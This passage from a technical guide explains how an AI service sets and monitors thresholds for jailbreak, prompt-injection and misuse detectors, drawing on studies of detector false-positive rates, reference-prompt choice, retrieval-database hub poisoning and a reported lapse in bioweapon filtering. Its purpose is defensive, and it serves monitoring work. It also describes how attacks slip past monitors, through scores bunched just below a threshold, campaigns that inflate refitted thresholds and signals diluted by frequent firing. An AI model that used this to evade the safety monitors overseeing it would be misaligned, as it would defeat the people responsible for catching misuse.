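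Tied scores can cause a larger error than sampling. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of setting a threshold for detecting phishing and spam emails. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to give a probability of phishing, returned only 11 different values. A threshold set on the validation data for a target FPR of 1% produced an FPR of 4.0% on the test emails. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the validation data included 1,705 legitimate emails. More probably, the chosen quantile fell on a tied score, and the rule flagged every email with that score.

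Temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave the same 4.0%, because neither can separate tied scores. Conformal p-values computed from 2,000 other legitimate emails put the threshold one step higher, which lowered the FPR to 0.8% and the TPR from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the same method lowered the FPR from 1.5% to 0.1% but also lowered the TPR from 88.7% to 56.4%. A fused score usually has fewer ties than its coarsest input, but a service should still choose the lowest threshold that keeps the share of benign messages flagged, including ties, within the budget.

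### From curated prompts to real users

A large held-out sample doesn't guarantee the target FPR if its messages differ from the service's real benign traffic. Bista and colleagues note that if the total variation distance between the two is $\varepsilon$, the FPR can be as high as $\alpha+\varepsilon$. For example, if a new customer group sends 1% of benign messages and the detectors flag all of that group's messages, the service's FPR rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or 11,000 false alerts a day.

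Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect of such a change on jailbreak detectors. They tested four that use a model's internal state:

- MTK, which follows from layer to layer whether a prompt is closer to harmless or harmful reference prompts
- GradSafe, which compares the prompt's gradients (how the model's weights would change in response to it) with those of safe and unsafe prompts
- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations
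- a linear probe

The windowed perplexity filter served as a baseline. The monitored models were four open chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The researchers set each threshold to give a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. The table gives the resulting FPRs.

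| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With 200 prompts, chance could push a single FPR to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 results are higher than that. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 exceeded 5%. The small Dolly sample does not explain the gap, because MTK's FPR was lower with a threshold from an equally small sample of ToxicChat. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording also made little difference.

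MTK and the linear probe had an additional problem because their benign reference prompts included other prompts from Dolly. Both detectors therefore gave Dolly prompts especially low scores, which made the threshold too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter has no reference prompts and also exceeded its budget. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still imperfectly.

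Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the FPRs close to 5% but reduced detection. Across twelve families of jailbreaks, MTK's average TPR on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the probe's fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. Much of the apparent detection with thresholds set on curated data had come from flagging far more messages than the budget allowed.

### Attacks just below the threshold

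After this correction, MTK on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.942 for the SAA family but caught only 11.4% of SAA prompts, because their scores were bunched just below the threshold. When the realised FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, the TPR rose from 11.4% to 100%. If benign and SAA scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUROC would give a TPR of about 72% at an FPR of 5%.

This is possible, for example, in the extreme case where every prompt in a family has the same score and 5.8% of benign prompts score higher. The AUROC would be 0.942, but moving the threshold from a 5% FPR to a 6% FPR would raise the share of the family caught from none to all.

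In 11 of the 16 pairs of an internal detector and a model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a TPR below 20%. Excluding SAA leaves nine such pairs, and the Zulu family accounts for eight of them.

At a target FPR of 1%, the highest average TPR of any internal detector was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK had the highest average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but its average TPR was 17.4%. The researchers tested each FPR on only 500 prompts, where 1% is five false alerts, and the realised rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. They did not test the example service's 0.1% budget, but a stricter threshold cannot catch more attacks.

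At the 1% setting, the perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, while no internal detector caught more than 0.2%. On Vicuna it caught 25.2%. At the 5% setting, GradSafe also caught 81.2% of SAA on Llama-2, and MTK caught all of it on Mistral. Perplexity's average AUROC over the twelve families was only 0.52 to 0.60, so a service that chose detectors by overall AUROC would discard the one that catches SAA on those three models at the 1% setting.

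These results favour combining the detectors' scores, perhaps by taking the maximum, since often only one detector responds to SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues did not combine detectors, so their results don't show which combination rule would work best. They also used only published attacks, made no attempt to evade the detectors, and counted attack prompts whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer.

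### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's scores also depend on which harmful and harmless reference prompts it compares against. In a controlled experiment, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA attacks but were not in the test set. They then reset the threshold to give an FPR of 5%. Each TPR below is an average over three sets of reference prompts.

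| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

As a control, the researchers replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful ones, and SAA detection did not improve on any model. Detection of the other families fell slightly more than with the SAA-like prompts on Llama-2, but much less on Mistral. Adding examples of a missed attack can therefore fix that gap but make the detector miss more of the other attacks, and on Mistral it did not fix the original gap.

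The choice of reference prompts can affect detection even when nobody chooses them to target a particular attack. SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% when MTK's reference prompts were redrawn at random and the test prompts stayed the same. Of about 50 random seeds, the one in MTK's released code gave the highest average AUROC on three of the four models and the second highest on the fourth. Published results for such a detector may therefore be better than a service would get with its own reference prompts.

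### Guarantees for whole conversations

The quantile rule applies to single messages, but a service may want to limit false alerts per conversation. If each message has a 0.1% chance of a false alert, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has up to a 2% chance of at least one. Conformal risk control sets one threshold for the whole conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a monitor that scores a conversation as it develops and raises an alarm at the first score past the threshold.

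Their score is the probability that the conversation is safe, so the alarm goes off when it falls too low. For a score that rises with suspicion, the method counts how many of $n$ harmless conversations would raise an alert at each threshold $\tau$. If that number is $k(\tau)$, it chooses

$$\hat\tau = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha\right\}$$

With one message per conversation, this is the conformal version of the quantile rule. If the held-out and future conversations are exchangeable, the FPR averaged over possible samples is at most $\alpha$. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the FPR at or below $\alpha$ for a chosen share of samples.

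The same method can limit missed misuse. With 200 labelled misuse conversations and a 10% limit on misses, the service would choose the highest threshold that misses no more than 19 of them. This would not guarantee anything about false alerts, and the limit would hold only for misuse like the labelled examples.

The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on both of the study's datasets of harmful conversations. On FineHarm, with a detector trained for that task, the method caught nearly all harmful conversations. On conversations between a language model and people hired to attack it, with Llama Guard as the detector, no method caught more than 80%. A more elaborate method based on sequential tests caught more harmful conversations than the single threshold on the second dataset but fewer on the first, and it was slower to raise alarms on both. The lowest false-alarm limit the paper mentions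 is 5%, so it doesn't show how the method performs at 0.1%.

Conformal risk control would not have prevented the failures in the ToxicChat experiment, because Dolly prompts and real users' prompts are not exchangeable. A service needs labelled conversations from its own traffic.

### Thresholds across several known sources

When traffic comes from several sources, a threshold that works on average can fail for one of them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* uses simulated streams of attack prompts to set the threshold for its jailbreak detector, Persist-3. It chooses the lowest threshold that raises an alarm on at most 1% of streams from a single known source and at most 5% of streams that switch between two known sources.

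An alarm here means the attacks appear to come from a new source. To reduce chance alarms, Persist-3 requires three consecutive results above the threshold. The researchers tested eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. Persist-3 detected the switch to an unknown method in 45.8% of streams, and a version that used the whole history detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of the 1,835 streams from a single known source. Attacks that resembled a known source were the hardest to detect.

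Adding Persist-3 to an existing jailbreak detector raised the share of successful attacks blocked from 39.7% to 47.1% with MTK, and from 30.4% to 37.4% with Prompt Guard 2. These figures come from replaying recorded streams and assume that sending a prompt for stricter review prevents the harmful answer. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream for review, which meant reviewing an extra 8% to 12% of prompts.

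The guarantees assume that prompts from one source are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that an attacker stays with a source for at least 12 prompts. The study measured false alarms only on attack prompts, so a misuse monitor would first have to separate those from benign traffic. A service could run the detector on confirmed alerts, where an alarm would indicate that the service's TPR estimates no longer apply.

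### One threshold for 16 benchmarks

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, test a prompt injection and jailbreak detector at a single threshold across 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 samples. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score while keeping the overall FPR at or below 1%. At that threshold, the detector caught 95.4% of attacks.

The researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they work for the company that sells the detector (Constellation Network, *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard*, 2026). They also led the detector's development, according to Constellation Network's *Why We Built Gate AI*.

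Goehausen and Sousa chose the threshold on the same predictions they used to report the 1% FPR, so that figure is also not an independent check of the threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe the threshold as coming from separate validation data. The reported precision and recall imply roughly 3,000 benign samples, so the 1% figure is based on about 30 false positives.

The overall FPR hides differences between benchmarks. The paper gives FPRs of 2.7% on NotInject, which contains only benign prompts, and 1.4% on WildGuard's benign prompts, both above the 1% limit. The company's post gives 2.06% and 1.03% for the same sets. On ILION-Bench, the F1 score was 74.6% at the shared threshold. A threshold chosen for that benchmark raised F1 to 83.6%, with an FPR of 7.9%.

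The paper also compares detectors at equal FPRs, which is fairer than leaving each at its own threshold. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) warns that differences in FPR and recall may otherwise reflect threshold choices rather than the detectors' ability. But Goehausen and Sousa chose the matched thresholds on the same data they scored, which they acknowledge slightly favours their detector.

F1 is a poor guide for choosing a misuse monitor's threshold because it depends on the share of messages that are attacks. That share is about 72% in these samples, compared with 0.01% at the example service. F1 can also leave the threshold poorly determined. In five training runs, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 on the test data stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Goehausen and Sousa describe these thresholds as tightly clustered, but the range is wide, and the nearly equal scores suggest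 that F1 barely distinguishes between them.

### What to watch after launch

The realised FPR is easier to measure than the TPR because reviewers already read the alerts. If nearly all messages are benign, the FPR is approximately the number of false alerts divided by the number of messages. But the overall FPR can hide large differences between products, languages and detector versions.

Suppose the example service has two products. Its chat product handles 800,000 messages a day with an FPR of 0.05%, and its tool for security engineers handles 200,000 with an FPR of 0.3%. Together they produce 1,000 false alerts a day, which meets the target. If the security tool's traffic doubles to 400,000 messages a day while chat falls to 600,000, false alerts rise to 1,500 a day, even though neither the detectors nor the users' habits have changed.

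The service could raise the shared threshold until the product with the higher FPR meets the 0.1% target, but it would then miss more misuse in chat. It could instead compute p-values separately for each product, so that one threshold gives the same FPR on both. This requires enough benign messages from each product.

Small groups need to be observed for longer. A language with 2,000 messages a day should produce about two false alerts daily. It will produce four or more by chance about one day in seven, so a single bad day is weak evidence of a change. Over a week the expected number is 14, and 28 or more would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks. The share of messages above the old 99th percentile can reveal a change sooner, because about ten times as many messages exceed it as exceed the alert threshold. A rise could also come from an attack, so reviewers have to read a sample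 before anyone changes the threshold.

A sudden drop in alerts also needs investigation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for biological-weapons misuse did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. At the 0.05% flag rate of Cunningham and colleagues' system, that much traffic would have produced about 66,000 flags. A service can notice such a failure only by comparing each product's alerts with a traffic count that does not come from the detectors' own logs.

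The false-positive rate can stay on target even if the detectors miss more misuse, because an update could lower the scores of one family of attacks without affecting benign messages. The service should also keep a set of labelled attacks, score it with each new version and compare the TPR for each family at the threshold in use.

Any change to a detector, its prompt, its reference data, the normalisation or the fusion weights requires refitting the threshold before the change launches. So does a new version of the monitored model, because an activation probe reads that model's internal state. Between updates, a new product or language, or an FPR outside the range chance would explain, is a reason to refit. Refitting automatically on recent, unreviewed traffic is risky because an attack campaign could raise the threshold.

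Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new detector, collecting fresh benign messages that it has not trained on, scoring them, and recomputing the ranks before deploying it. They warn that confirmed benign messages are not a random sample, because many come from cases that the system cleared automatically or that analysts reviewed. The old version cleared messages because they scored low, so a threshold based mainly on those messages would be too low. A random sample of all traffic avoids this bias, and reviewers need to check only its highest-scoring messages for misuse.

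## What normalised scores no longer say about absolute risk

Z-normalisation with stored, fixed statistics is reversible, so for a single detector it loses nothing. Anyone who has the benign mean and standard deviation can recover the raw score:

$$s = \mu_B + \sigma_B z$$

Message X has a z-score of 3.0 on the probe, which converts back to its logit of 0.5 (−4 + 1.5 × 3.0). The likelihood ratio for X is 40 on either scale, and a Platt curve fitted to the z-scores gives the same probabilities as one fitted to the logits. Neither score measures absolute risk, the probability that a message is misuse, and the service needs labelled messages to convert either one into that probability.

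### How the raw score disappears

If the service re-estimates the mean and standard deviation every day and keeps only the z-scores, a 3.0 from Monday and a 3.0 from Friday can stand for different logits, and nobody can recover the original values. T-normalised scores have the same problem unless the service stores the cohort's mean and standard deviation for every message.

Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, has a product that scores anomalies from 0 to 100, where 100 represents the biggest anomalies so far. When a bigger one arrives, the software lowers the scores of earlier anomalies. An analyst who looks up an anomaly that scored 98 last week may therefore find a lower score, even though the data from that week haven't changed.

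Pooling detectors under one cut-off also loses information if the alert doesn't record which detector raised it, because a z-score of 3.0 is much rarer among benign messages on the probe than on the guard model. Before version 6.5, Elastic's software normalised scores across all the data series in a job. Users were surprised when anomalies that looked large got low scores, which happened because other series contained more extreme anomalies. One anomaly in an airline's data scored 98 when the software analysed that airline alone.

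Ranks lose information through ties, and no stored statistic can separate tied messages again.

### The same score at different base rates

A benign reference set contains no misuse, so a score normalised against it can't reflect how common misuse is. In the earlier example, multiplying the three detectors' likelihood ratios gave X a fused ratio of 10,000.

| Base rate | Misuse messages a day | Probability that X is misuse |
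|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

X's combined p-value from Fisher's method is 0.001% in all three rows, although the base rate differs. Similarly, a cut-off's FPR doesn't show how much of a whole alert queue is misuse. With the normal distributions assumed earlier for the probe, a cut-off with an FPR of 0.1% catches 88% of misuse. Fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be misuse at the lowest base rate in the table, and 47% would be at the highest.

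EPSS, which estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit a software vulnerability within the next 30 days, reports both a probability and a percentile. According to the security company Minimus, a probability of 10% puts a vulnerability at about the 88th percentile, 25% at the 95th and 50% at the 98th. A vulnerability can therefore rank above about 88% of the others and still have a 90% chance of not being exploited in that period, while moving from the 95th to the 98th percentile doubles the risk.

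Measuring how closely unusualness tracks risk in a given application requires labels. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) compares the scores of hospital alerts, which flag statistical anomalies, with judgements of whether the alerts were right. On one of two questions, the share of true alerts rose from 25% among low scores to 66% among high ones. The AUROC was 0.64, meaning that a true alert outscored a false one about 64% of the time. Higher scores did indicate more risk, but a service that used them as a measure of risk would badly misjudge how large the risk was.

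### Severity and detector quality

A message at the 99.9th percentile of a spam detector and one at the 99.9th percentile of a weapons detector trigger the same alert. If both have a 1% probability of being misuse, and missing a weapons request does 1,000 times as much harm as missing spam, then leaving the weapons alert unread does 1,000 times as much harm on average. The shared scale makes the two alerts look equivalent, although normalisation doesn't remove any information about harm. The raw scores don't measure harm either, and even a perfect probability of misuse would leave it out.

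The names of normalised scores can also mislead readers. Elastic's *Troubleshooting machine learning anomaly detection and frequently asked questions* calls the 0-to-100 result an "anomaly severity score", but the number depends on how improbable the data are, not on how much damage they indicate. The page also uses "calibration" to mean normalisation, which could lead a reader to expect a probability.

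Even a useless detector has a 99.9th percentile, so its scores can be normalised like any other detector's. Suppose the service adds a fourth detector that outputs random numbers. Its benign p-values are valid because exactly 0.1% of benign messages have a p-value of 0.1% or lower. If the service raises an alert whenever any detector's p-value is that low, the new detector adds about 1,000 false alerts a day and catches one misuse message every ten days. If the number of alerts is fixed, these alerts displace some from detectors that work.

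Adding a detector can make a fusion worse even if the detector isn't random. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's computer systems, with 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack, and counted the attacks that each detection method found within ten false positives a day. One signal came from a neural network that flagged unlikely interactions, such as a service reading a dataset for the first time. Adding this signal to a fusion of other signals cut the share of attacks found from 52% to 33%. But on a real log of computer logins, the same kind of signal gave the fusion its only detection. The signal's value depended on the setting, so the service would have to measure it in its own setting with labelled attacks.

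### Fixed alert quotas

The loss is most serious when the service ranks each day's messages against each other and flags the top 0.1%. The table compares this rule with a fixed cut-off on the probe.

| Rule | Misuse that day | Alerts | Misuse caught | Misuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% of the day's messages | 100 | 1,000 | about 87 | about 13 |
| Top 0.1% of the day's messages | 5,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 4,000 |
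| Fixed cut-off, FPR of 0.1% | 100 | about 1,090 | about 88 | about 12 |
| Fixed cut-off, FPR of 0.1% | 5,000 | about 5,400 | about 4,400 | about 600 |

With a quota of 1,000 alerts, even a perfect detector would miss 4,000 of the 5,000 misuse messages. The number of alerts is the same on both days, so a chart of daily alerts would not show the surge. The reviewers would probably notice it, because nearly every alert would now be actual misuse, but no one else would see it unless the service tracked their findings.

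*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a security tool for systems in which a language model looks up passages in a database before it answers. An attacker can plant a "hub" in the database, an item that comes up in response to many unrelated searches. The tool gives each item a weighted sum of several suspicion scores, the main one a z-score based on the median and MAD. It labels items at or above the 99th percentile HIGH risk and those between the 98th and 99th MEDIUM. If the percentiles come from the database under inspection, the tool labels about 10,000 items HIGH in every database of a million, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

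The researchers' audit shows why a fixed level helps. They ran the tool on a million ordinary web passages with no planted items, and every passage scored below 10. Planted hubs in their other experiments scored between 13 and 17. They suggest investigating anything above 10, which would have raised no alerts on the clean passages. The level needs checking for each database, because the planted hubs came from other collections with only about 5,000 items each.

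A quota can also fill up with harmless items. One test included 15 harmless hubs that matched searches on all subjects and ten planted hubs that each targeted one subject. With a quota of ten alerts, the tool caught none of the planted hubs, although their AUROC was 0.995. It caught all ten when run only on searches about the targeted subject. Large attacks also masked planted items. Average AUROC across five collections fell from 1.00 when planted items made up at most 2% of a collection to 0.82 when they made up 30%.

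### Fusion by rarity in a simulated company

Canale's main fusion method gives more weight to rarer signals. If a detection rule gives a signal the score $s$ and fires $f$ times a day, the signal's weight is

$$w = \frac{s}{1+f/10}$$

A rule that fires once a day keeps 91% of its score, and one that fires 100 times keeps 9%. Each person, device or service has a running risk $r$, which every new signal about it increases:

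$$r \leftarrow 1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

The risk halves every six hours. It triggers an alert at 0.7 if at least two signals support it or a single signal has a weight of 0.5.

This ranked alerts well. The stronger discount detected 62% of attacks with 30 false positives a day, while a much milder, logarithmic discount produced 290 at the same detection rate. With a limit of ten false positives a day, the stronger discount detected 49% of attacks, compared with 10% for the milder one.

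The risk values did poorly as probabilities. Canale reports a Brier score of 0.24 for this method, hardly better than the 0.25 that comes from giving every alert a probability of 50%. A tuned method that also spreads risk between connected people, devices and services scored 0.10. Canale concludes that fusion scores rank alerts but are not probabilities.

The gap between the two methods' Brier scores probably has less to do with calibration than it seems, because the score also depends on the share of alerts that are true. In one two-day simulation, 57% of the first method's alerts and 90% of the second's were true. If each method had assigned its own share to every alert as the probability, the Brier scores would have been 0.245 and 0.091. If the shares were similar in the runs behind the reported figures, neither method's risk values were much better than a constant, and the second method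 scored better mainly because it raised fewer false alerts.

The share of alerts that are true also depends on the simulation's base rate, about 49 attacks a day for a company of 200 people. Canale acknowledges that this is far more than a real company would face. If attacks were 100 times rarer and false alerts equally common, the 57% share would fall to about 1.3%, but the alerts would still have risk values of 0.7 or more.

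Weighting signals by rarity fails when a useful signal becomes common. One signal fired whenever a program ran for the first time in the company. When staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, its weight fell sharply, and the share of malicious new programs detected dropped from 70% to 5%. A classifier that read the program files still detected 95% on its own, so the attacks were still detectable. The formula counts every firing, so an attack could also lower the weight of the signals it triggers. If a campaign made a rule fire 100 times a day instead of once, each signal from that rule would count a tenth as much.

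### The case for relative scores

These losses matter less if reviewers can read only a fixed number of messages. Reviewers who read 1,000 messages a day need the 1,000 most suspicious ones, and a correct ranking is enough to find them. Multiplying every message's odds of misuse by ten would not change the list. However, deciding whether 1,000 reviews a day are enough requires knowing the absolute risk.

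P-values also keep the workload predictable without any labels. The limit on false alerts described earlier applies to p-values computed from ranks. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) proves a similar limit for anomaly detectors that model the probability distribution of their data, so one threshold can stay in place while a detector's model changes over time. This proof assumes that the data follow the model, so an alert rate well above the limit means the model no longer fits.

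Using probabilities fitted on old labels can be worse than using no probabilities. If an update raises all of the probe's logits by 1 and the service keeps its old Platt curve and cost-based threshold of 0.2%, false alerts rise from about 2,300 a day to about 15,000. With p-values, the service can keep the FPR at 0.1% just by rescoring its benign reference set with the updated probe, which requires no examples of misuse.

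The simulation includes a similar failure. The classifier for program files had learned to recognise the tools that programmers had used to build harmless software, so its confident verdicts were often wrong on harmless software built with unfamiliar tools. At the highest rate of new installations, the system produced 582 false positives a day when these verdicts raised alerts directly, but 47 when they passed through the rarity-weighted fusion, which discounted the signal because it fired so often. However, with the fusion, the system found only 49% of the malicious programs instead of 98%.

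Normalising scores within groups can reveal a change that raw scores hide. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) first flags the 5% of bus trips with the highest anomaly scores across the whole dataset. It describes this as an inspection budget of about 57 trips a day, not an estimate of how many trips are abnormal. Some bus lines had high scores every day and used up most of the budget, and on the worst day in the data this first rule flagged only 5.7% of trips. The paper then standardises scores within each line and flags trips more than 1.645 standard deviations above the line's mean. This second rule compares each line with its own history but lets the total number of alerts change from day to day. It flagged 29.3% of trips on the worst day, compared with 6.1% overall. The trips were not labelled, so it is unclear how many of the extra alerts were correct.

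### What a frozen reference restores

A service gets the same flexibility by comparing messages with a frozen benign reference set instead of the day's traffic. In the earlier table, a surge to 5,000 misuse messages then raises alerts from about 1,090 to about 5,400. Reviewers still can't read them all, but the increase shows that the service needs more reviewers or has to act against the accounts responsible.

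A frozen reference goes out of date. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of data and set its threshold for an FPR of 0.1%. Over the next 11 months its AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but in one month the FPR reached 0.62%, which would be about 6,200 false alerts a day at the example service. With monthly retraining, the FPR stayed between 0.03% and 0.19% in all but one month. A frozen threshold also can't guarantee that the workload stays within a limit. When Canale fixed the fusion thresholds in advance, the tuned and rarity-weighted methods averaged 8.7 to 11.0 false positives a day, but each exceeded the limit of ten in two to four of seven test simulations.

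The service should therefore replace the reference at planned intervals and score a few days of traffic against both the old and new versions. Any difference in alert counts comes from the new reference rather than from a change in user behaviour. The service can also use a recent reference to order the queue and an older one to watch for trends.

### Raw scores and a count at a fixed level

A service that keeps the raw scores can repair most normalisation errors. It can recompute old z-scores with different statistics, or fit probabilities months later when labels become available. Elastic stores each anomaly's estimated probability, initial score and current score. The probability describes how unusual the data were, so storing it makes old and new anomalies comparable but doesn't show how dangerous they were.

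Storing three eight-byte scores for each of a million daily messages takes only 24 megabytes a day, or about 9 gigabytes a year. It is harder to record which detector version, prompt and reference set produced each score, but this matters because a raw score from an unknown version is no more useful than a z-score whose mean and standard deviation have been lost.

With raw scores available, the service can also count the messages above a fixed level each day, whatever the alert threshold does. This count can even estimate the base rate. If $a$ is the share of all messages above the level, and the FPR and TPR are those at that level, the estimated base rate is

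$$\hat\pi = \frac{a-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

One benign message in 10,000 has a probe logit above 1.58, as do about 71% of misuse messages under the earlier assumptions. On an ordinary day, about 170 messages exceed this level, 100 of them benign. If there are 5,000 misuse messages instead of the usual 100, the count rises to about 3,600, and the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.5%. Even 200 misuse messages would raise the count to about 240, well beyond what chance would normally produce.

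The accuracy of the estimate depends on the two rates. If a new group of harmless users raised the FPR at this level from 0.01% to 0.03%, the formula would give about 380 misuse messages a day when the true number was still 100. A new kind of attack with low scores would not affect the count. The count can therefore prompt a reviewer to read a sample of the high-scoring messages, but it can't replace that reading. Each detector update also requires a new level.

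### Thresholds that reflect harm

Separate thresholds for each category of misuse can make alerts depend on severity again. Suppose the example service's 100 daily misuse messages are 99 spam messages and one weapons request. Missing a spam message is as bad as 100 false alerts, and missing a weapons request is as bad as 100,000. Each category has its own detector, with normally distributed scores that average three standard deviations higher on misuse than on benign messages. The table gives the resulting likelihood-ratio thresholds and false alerts.

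| Category | Likelihood ratio needed | False alerts a day | False alerts a day if the total is 1,000 | TPR if the total is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 101 | about 1,200 | about 50 | 19% |
| Weapons | 10 | about 11,700 | about 950 | 46% |

Thresholds based only on the costs would allow almost 13,000 false alerts a day. To reduce that to 1,000, the service has to multiply the likelihood ratio required for an alert by about 12 in both categories, which is equivalent to assigning a higher cost to reviewers' time. A shared percentile threshold would produce 500 false alerts a day from each detector and catch 39% of each kind of misuse. Compared with the shared percentile, the category thresholds catch about one more weapons request every two weeks but miss 19 more spam messages a day.

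The result depends on how much worse a missed request is than a false alert, which nobody can measure precisely. If missing a weapons request were only as bad as 10,000 false alerts, both categories would need a likelihood ratio of about 100, and the shared percentile would be right. The service also needs labelled examples to estimate each detector's likelihood ratios. With one weapons request a day, collecting 200 real examples would take at least 200 days.

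Carelessly set rewards and penalties can imply a threshold that nobody would choose. Canale used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to close false alerts. The main part of the reward was +1 for closing a false alert, −1 for closing an attack, 0 for sending a false alert to review and +0.5 for sending an attack to review. If an alert has a probability $p$ of being an attack, the average reward is $1-2p$ for closing it and $0.5p$ for reviewing it, so closing has the higher reward whenever $p$ is below 0.4. Few security teams would knowingly dismiss an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. After each of the six training runs on a subset of attack types, the model closed between 43% and 86% of the alerts about unfamiliar attacks, up from 36% before training. Canale suggests the reward as an explanation but could not test it directly.

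A simpler option is to send the most severe signals straight to reviewers. In Canale's recommended system, signals that are both rare and severe bypass the language model that triages the other alerts. This increased the share of attacks found by up to 1.9 percentage points and added about 0.2 false positives a day. Someone has to decide in advance which signals are severe, but doesn't have to put a number on the harm.

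### Labelling a random sample

All of these remedies depend on error rates that can change without warning, so the service also needs labels that don't depend on its detectors. A random sample of 1,000 messages is enough to detect a large surge in misuse. It would contain two or more cases only 0.5% of the time if there were 100 misuse messages a day, but 96% of the time if there were 5,000. Reading such a sample once a week would take one-seventh of the reviewers' time.

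The same sample can't detect smaller changes. Even if none of 10,000 sampled messages were misuse, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 300 misuse messages a day. The service could instead sample high-scoring messages more heavily and weight the results to correct for this. That gives more precise estimates near the threshold but leaves few labels for low-scoring messages, which would include any attack that evades every detector.

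Random labelling takes reviewers' time and requires them to read private conversations, nearly all of them from harmless users. Reviewers may also fail to recognise misuse that an attacker has split into innocent-looking requests. But the harmless messages in the sample can replace the frozen reference when it gets old.
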